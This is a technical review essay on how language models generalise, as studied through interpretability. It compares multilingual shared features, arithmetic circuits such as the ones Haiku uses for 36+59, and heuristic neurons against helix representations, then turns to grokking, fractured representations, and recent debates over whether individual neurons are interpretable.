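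Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger claim that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in two of the models it seldom did for function words such as articles and prepositions. English equivalents appeared least often in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and most often in Gemma-2-27b, which is listed in the paper as having one training language.

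These results are ambiguous in the same way as Wendler and colleagues', but Schut and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, which doesn't rely on the logit lens. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to influence its output. They computed vectors for topics such as "animal" from example sentences in each language, and tested which were best at making a model write about the topic in the language of the prompt. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were language-neutral, vectors from all the languages should have worked about equally well.

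That argument counts against a perfectly neutral space. It doesn't follow that the models think in English. An English vector could not change the topic of a Mandarin sentence unless the two languages shared something, and English vectors may work better simply because a model trained mostly on English has more precise representations of English sentences. Schut and colleagues also found evidence that models store a fact separately from its language. They mixed a model's activations for the same question in two languages, such as Dutch and English:

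h = α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

As α went from 0 to 1, the answer's language changed, but the models remained about as accurate as they were in the two languages. They tended to answer in English over much of the range.

Lindsey and colleagues reply to both papers that Haiku's middle-layer features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on extra features for saying the word in that language. English quotation marks act indirectly, by suppressing features that would suppress the English answer. On this account, English has an advantage mostly in the final steps, when the model turns a meaning into a word. This fits the logit lens results, since the logit lens uses the model's own output step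 and so would pick up any bias towards English words, but it fits the steering results less obviously.

### Models trained without English

A more direct test is to train a model on no English at all. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the closest replication of the multilingual results. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one further model on equal parts of the other four languages. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

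To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the text sequences in each language on which it was active. If p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of that count, the feature's score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one active equally often in only two languages scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

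In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, as did the model trained without English, whose score peaked in layers 5 and 6. This is the best evidence that the representations shared in the middle layers are not simply English ones, at least in small models. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, but that is too strong, because their 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer. They themselves suggest that a model may need a minimum size before the pattern appears.

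Harrasse and colleagues only partly confirmed other parts of the account of Haiku. When they replaced one language's features with another's in the late layers, the word in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes. They found early features for the output language in some contexts, such as after the quotation mark in a prompt about opposites, but not consistently elsewhere. The language pathway in Haiku's antonym graphs may therefore partly depend on the format of those prompts. Circuits that predict articles and similar words were mostly specific to one language, as Schut and colleagues found in larger models.

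In the same paper, Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, but these figures deserve caution. Under their definition, a feature is specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them, so the definition can't produce overlaps anywhere near this large.

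A model can have the right shared features in its middle layers and still do worse in some languages because it has trouble getting from words to concepts or back again. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and found that its features changed most in the late layers. They also found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often breaks Arabic words into small fragments, and that the model uses its first few layers to put them back together.

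Opposites may also be an unusually favourable example. Diera and Scherp (*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, 2026) gave three open models pairs of words and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify how the words were related. In all three models, antonyms were the easiest relation to identify and synonyms the hardest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest, the probe's best accuracy was 98% for antonyms and 74% for synonyms. Altering a small set of SAE features reliably changed the probe's classifications in this model, but had weak or unstable effects in the two smaller ones. These results suggest that other relations between words may have less clear-cut features, but the experiment doesn't replicate the antonym circuit, because it used only English and measured effects on the probe rather than on the model's answers.

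### Adding 36 and 59

Translation changes a question's form but keeps its content. The main evidence for transfer between tasks comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrived at 95. To work out what each feature does, they plotted its activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a feature that detects the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that detects last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

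The graph contains parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A further pathway has intermediate precision. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

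Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. They also explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, u(a) + v(b). Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

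[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the model needs features for particular pairs before it can combine them into a feature for the sum in a later step.

Interventions mostly confirmed that the pathways are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit, the rest of the last-digit pathway weakened but the size estimate stayed largely intact. When they suppressed the rough-size features, the last-digit pathway was unaffected. Suppressing the lookup-table feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which is consistent with losing the last digit but keeping the approximate size. Some details are harder to explain. With the "ends in 6" features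 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The mechanism also applies to other sums. Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct connections between features that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections made sense given what the features detect. They found the same structure in their 18-layer research model. When Haiku was asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding digit by digit with a carry, but the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before.

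### One addition feature in many settings

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was active, and found it in settings with no plus sign. A model that had learned a separate method for each kind of text would use this feature only for written sums.

In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where the model had to predict that an observation period starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. Earlier periods in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a table of a company's monthly costs, it was active where the next entry, $35,820, comes from adding roughly $9,000 to $26,880. It was also often active in academic citations. For example, the first volume of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and calculating that year means adding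 a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6.

The researchers traced the *Polymer* citation in full. Five features from the graphs for plain sums were active, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup-table feature changed the model's prediction, mostly by affecting later "sum" features. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

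Together, the two results make a good case that Haiku calculates the year with the same parts it uses for 36 + 59, rather than recalling a memorised citation. The suppression result is the better evidence, because it shows that the original answer depended on the addition feature. The change to 1998 would not be enough on its own, since a strong enough push towards numbers ending in 8 might override a memorised year. The results don't show how common this reuse is. The researchers started from the feature and looked for texts where it was active, so they would not have found texts that require adding 6 and 9 but where the model uses something else.

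Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects. By default they promote the answer "9", but when features that respond to the type of expression are active, they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think the graph suggests a general strategy, in which the same lookup-table features do the basic calculation and features for the context determine how the result is used.

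Even on this account, the shared part is quite narrow. The feature for 6 and 9 covers one pair of last digits, and Ameisen and colleagues note that their findings broadly agree with earlier work describing arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics. Before any of these features can help, the model also has to recognise that a citation or a column of costs calls for addition, and pick out the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this. It could have an abstract feature for situations that require addition, or it could have learned separate cues for journals, tables of measurements and accounts. In the second case, it would add correctly in a new setting only if one of those cues happened to apply.

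## The view that models generalise through many narrow rules

On the second view, most of a language model's competence comes from rules about as narrow as Haiku's addition feature for 6 and 9. The model seems to have a general ability because its rules together cover nearly everything people ask. The best evidence again comes from arithmetic, where researchers can test every input in a range and know the right answer to each.

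Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general method or memorised sums. These heuristics are a large set of simple rules that each respond to some numerical pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

### Finding and sorting the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare calculations such as "226-68=", using the four basic operations and numbers up to 300. Each of these numbers is a single token in all four models.

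The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three heads that mattered for every operation copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. A probe could reliably read the answer only at that position, and only from about the middle of the model's 32 layers onwards. In those layers the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so they must produce the answer.

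They then patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and kept the 200 most influential in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons. The model still gave correct answers high scores when they held every other neuron in those layers at its average value. On average, about 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for another, so they treated the four operations as separate circuits.

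To find out what a neuron does, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to see which answers it promotes. A program then compared each neuron with a list of possible rules. Some rules concern the size of a number or of the result, others its digits or its remainder after division, and one applies when both numbers are equal. If k prompts fit a rule, the program takes the k prompts to which the neuron responds most strongly and calculates

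score = (how many of these k prompts fit the rule) / k

A neuron counts as following a rule if it scores at least 0.6 on that rule, and it can follow several. By this test, 91% of the important neurons follow at least one.

That figure is less impressive than it seems. The researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and the list is long, with ranges of several widths, remainders for eleven divisors and many digit patterns. A neuron can also count as matching a rule when 40% of the prompts that activate it most strongly don't fit that rule.

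### How weak rules pick one answer

The paper gives the example 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when the first is even, and pass this information to later layers.

The range neuron alone leaves 31 candidates. Two more rules of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues found, chosen here for illustration, are enough to single out the answer:

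| Rule for the result | Numbers from 0 to 999 that fit |
|---|---|
| Lies between 150 and 180 | 31 |
| Ends in 8 | 100 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 333 |

Only 158 fits all three. Another 44 numbers fit two of them, such as 168, 155 and 188.

Suppose each rule adds 3 to the raw score of every number that fits. Then 158 is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as 168, but 44 numbers are as probable as 168 and hundreds more are less probable, so the probability of 158 is only about 24%. If each rule adds 6, because twice as many neurons implement it, the probability rises to about 90%. A model with hundreds of such neurons can therefore give a high probability to an answer that no single neuron identifies.

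The rules in the table are narrow, but they aren't a memorised list of answers. Each requires part of the subtraction, though none carries out all of it. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must combine the rough sizes of both numbers, and a last-digit rule depends on both last digits.

### What ablation showed

If the rules matter, removing one should mostly harm the calculations it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons miss prompts that fit their rule and because other rules still support the right answer.

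In a second test, the researchers worked out which rules apply to each prompt's numbers and correct answer, then removed the neurons that best match those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons that match other rules. This is the paper's strongest result, because the researchers could tell from the arithmetic alone which neurons a given calculation depends on.

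However, the ablations don't show that the rules work independently. A model might instead compute 158 by a single general method and then use separate neurons to turn it into a token, some for numbers ending in 8 and others for numbers between 150 and 180. Removing those neurons would harm the model's answers in the same way.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest copy that did well at arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On the paper's website, Nikankin and colleagues conclude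 that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely.

Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for settling that question. According to the paper, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right for numbers up to 300, so it could hardly have been using a general method. Llama3-8B gets 97% and 96% right, but the researchers used Pythia because its training checkpoints are public.

### Numbers on a helix

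Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more uniform method in some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent a single number. The vector for a number a turned out to be close to

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

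where C is a matrix fitted to the model. B(a) has nine entries. The first grows steadily with a, and each pair of the others gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, hence the name.

The circles work like dials. On the dial for T = 10, the number 47 sits at 7/10 of a turn and 38 at 8/10. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as half a turn, so the last digit is 5. On the dial for T = 100, the turns add up to 85/100. Together the two dials give 85 without a carry. The numbers 85 and 185 have the same position on both dials, but the steadily growing entry is different for each.

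To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a vector for the right number. The model's real vector raised the correct answer's raw score by up to 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix entries raised it by up to 7.21, and one rebuilt from the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by up to 6.13. Removing the helix impaired the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

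They then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. The central step remains unexplained. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as

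cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark also find that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to get 80% of the sums right. In their account, a neuron for "result ends in 8" responds to one position on the dial for T = 10, and a neuron for a range of results responds to the dial with a longer period. The Clock algorithm also ends by combining many weak signals, since each dial supports several answers and only their combination picks one.

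The two accounts disagree about whether the model represents the sum before its neurons start promoting particular answers. In the Clock algorithm, it does so as a helix for a + b, which all the later neurons depend on. Independent heuristics would not need this shared representation. For GPT-J, the evidence favours the helix. At some layers, the nine entries for a + b account for the model's state at the final position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

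The result is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which is by far the best of the three models at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified methods, partly because the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J. The helix also has limits. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space from smaller numbers, and the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other numerical tasks, including division by 5. So even the more uniform method may be one of several.

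Rules that each cover only some numbers can still work in many settings. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems. In each model, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats, and these neurons tended to follow the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, and over 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

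Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentage suggests, because both runs used the same numbers and the copied activations were therefore already pushing towards the correct answer. The repair's success shows that later parts of the model read these neurons in a similar way in every format, but not that the failed run would have calculated correctly with better input. The study dates from July 2026, but its models belong to a family that Meta released in 2024, so it is unclear whether the much stronger models of 2026 add in the same way.

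### Grokking

Small networks sometimes do move from memorised answers to a general method. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets all its training questions right while failing the others. Much later, with no new data, its accuracy on the others rises sharply. Researchers call this "grokking".

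Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and addition into rotation, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also explains. For a frequency k, a number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, and the network uses trigonometric identities to add two such angles. Each possible answer c then receives a score of the form

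score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. One frequency would separate the answers poorly. With p = 113 and k = 1, the number next to the correct one still scores 0.998. A second frequency of k = 40 gives that neighbour −0.61, which brings its total to 0.39 against 2 for the right answer. Unlike the heuristics in Llama3-8B, each of these votes works for every pair of inputs.

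The network learns this method gradually. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which the memorised parts disappear. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the sudden improvement as part of the cleanup. The general circuit exists before then, but noise from the memorised answers masks it.

The result raised hopes that long enough training would turn memorised answers into general methods in large models too. But even in small networks, the outcome depends on the setup. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking weakened as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five.

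The evidence from large models is mixed. The helix in GPT-J closely resembles the small networks' method, although GPT-J learned from general text. The Pythia checkpoints showed no switch from one method to another, but the analysis began at step 23,000 and could have missed an earlier switch. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local grokking" in OLMoE. Each layer of this model contains several MLPs, called experts, and uses only some of them for any token. After the model had memorised its training examples, its choices of experts became more similar across examples as generalisation improved. This suggests that the model was finding structure the examples share. But experts are large, and two examples can use the same one for different calculations.

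### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that more training and data will necessarily improve how a network organises what it has learned. They propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. "Fractured" means a network stores one concept, such as how to add, as several disconnected copies that it uses in different contexts. "Entangled" means things that should be separate interfere with one another, so changing the hair colour in a generated image might also change the leaves behind it.

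Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour. Because every possible input is a point in the image, a researcher can display any neuron's output across all inputs as another image. Some of these networks, including one that draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations.

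Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the Picbreeder network that produces the skull, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the image. The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns, with no symmetry until the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network sometimes opened the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distorted the image in meaningless ways.

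The comparison shows that networks can behave identically but have very different internals. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the disorder appeared only along the directions they had chosen, and found that it persisted along others. They suggest that the order of learning explains the difference, because Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry long before they found a skull. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

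It is much less certain that the result carries over to language models. The trained network had only one image to learn, and nothing in its training favoured a reusable representation of symmetry, whereas a language model is trained on addition in many contexts and has limited capacity to store a separate copy of the skill for each. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to others. The Picbreeder networks also had an advantage, because people selected their ancestors over many generations for variations that looked interesting.

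Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but when the items were chickens, ducks and geese it answered 10 in all three trials. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two questions. However, the same error would occur if it used one addition method for both but passed that method a wrong number from the animal question. Naganna and colleagues also show that a model can fail in one format while using largely the same neurons as in another.

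Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues and interpret Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 as a combination of heuristics. They also cite an analysis of a transformer trained on Othello moves, which had learned rules as specific as what to update when a disc lands on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. These cases support the claim that models break up concepts, but provide less evidence of harmful interference between the pieces.

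### What the view predicts about failures

If competence consists of many rules, failures should be patchy. A model that never carries when adding fails on a predictable set of sums, but a model with thousands of rules should fail wherever too few of them apply or their effects are too weak, which may include questions that look easy to a person. Kumar and colleagues expect the most trouble where training data are sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge. They also cite earlier findings that language models did much worse at familiar tasks under unusual conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9. More training on one kind of question might also leave the same fault in other kinds.

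On this view, wrong answers should often be near misses that satisfy most of the rules. GPT-J fits this prediction. Among its wrong numerical answers to addition questions, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% exactly 10 too high. A failure to carry doesn't seem to explain these errors, because answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The researchers instead attribute them to the final conversion into an answer, where the scores rise and fall with a period of 10. The Clock algorithm therefore predicts the same near misses, so these errors don't favour either account.

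Nikankin and colleagues tested directly whether Llama3-8B fails because it lacks rules for certain calculations. They compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer. Counting rules would therefore not have revealed where this model fails. Predicting its errors would require measuring how strongly each neuron contributes on the particular prompt, and the model would already have answered by the time a researcher had done so.

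## The view that the model's own neurons show how it generalises

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted into heuristics are parts of the model itself, so studying them required no SAE or transcoder. In late 2026, several researchers argued that studying neurons directly should be a normal way to study language models. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, made the boldest case in an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that learned features are an unnecessary step, because researchers adopted them to separate unrelated concepts mixed together in single neurons, and most neurons didn't mix concepts in this way. If he is right, a researcher can see how a model generalises by tracking which inputs a single neuron comes to respond to.

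### Recursive generalisation

One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that detected the letters "iy". As it grew, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The link is "diy", which contains the letters and means the same as the phrase. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might miss this link and think the letters and the phrase were unrelated. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches.

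The way networks learn makes such growth plausible. A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream regardless of what activates it. If the vector of a "diy" neuron makes words such as "shelf" and "paint" more probable, training can also improve predictions after "do it yourself", where those words are likely too, by slightly changing the weights that determine when the neuron is active.

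If recursive generalisation is right, a neuron's different functions should be closely related, whereas under superposition, knowing one function would tell a researcher almost nothing about the others.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the early image model behind the best-known cases of polysemantic neurons. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons alone therefore can't explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network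 had neurons for specific cars.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah, now head of interpretability at Anthropic, found in 2019. A car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons in a combination from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars also has a new explanation. Cammarata thinks these images share a V shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases help test the explanation, because people can find a link between almost any two things after the fact, but a good description also predicts what else will activate the neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*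 reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common element.

The pool table example also shows a limit of this view. A neuron can extend to new inputs without helping the network classify them correctly, since a V shape in a picture of a pool table is not evidence of a cat. The neuron's growth shows which inputs the network treats as similar, but whether the network classifies them correctly depends on the other neurons active at the same time.

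### The Qwen3-32B audit

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts "poles" rather than neurons. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the incoming vector, and g and u are lists of the neuron's weights. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so SiLU(g · h) works as a gate. If g · h is 4 and u · h is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If u · h is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and different inputs can activate each.

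Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models.

These percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts, as he acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold adds to the list of things it responds to. The percentages also depend on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Related activations can also look unrelated. The audit tool listed some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron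 that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words.

News reports compare the 90% with the result of a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Critics object that the two figures aren't comparable. The models, tools and criteria differ, and one figure counts neurons while the other counts poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

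Comparing results within one model removes some of these differences. With modern AI tools, Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sample is large enough to keep the sampling error to about 4 percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools or a more lenient criterion, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

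Neel Nanda, who worked on the grokking study and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection has some force because a long enough description can make nearly anything sound like one job. For example, one of Cammarata's neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. To test such a description, researchers have to use it to predict when the neuron will be active.

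### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which is a companion to his essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like OLMoE, uses only some of its experts for each token. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it, which a judge model then had to use.

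In one test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes this fairly easy, since a neuron for Colorado is harder to predict on passages about Utah than on recipes. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is active in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages. The judge would then label about 51 of the 1,000 passages active, and only about one of those labels would be right.

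A second test required more detailed descriptions. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, so Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones the judge had guessed, token by token, from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. It is a better test of understanding, because the guesses have to be good enough for the model itself to use. However, it covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The agents' descriptions were also good enough to be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

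Tigges and colleagues also redefined a neuron's function. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

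This reply to Nanda only partly succeeds. Identifying a mode by what the neuron does in the model is less subjective than deciding whether two texts seem related, but researchers still have to choose how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. Tigges and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and say that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions.

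### How many neurons a model needs

Readable neurons are of limited use if a model needs a huge number of them for every token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that the neurons are already sparse and that most of their influence comes from strong activations.

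A pseudonymous reply tested whether this holds elsewhere. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed rises in all four families of ordinary models, those without experts:

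| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The reply also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. Besides the experts it selects for each token, this model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are included, Tigges and colleagues kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.

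Neurons in such models may also look clean because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, sends each expert an already sorted selection of tokens. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the router receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

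The growing numbers of neurons make it harder to understand a whole network, as Cammarata hoped to do, but they are less of a problem for explaining one answer. Keeping the loss low requires every neuron that matters for any possible next word, but a circuit for a single behaviour can leave most of them out. Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing such circuits directly in MLP neurons.

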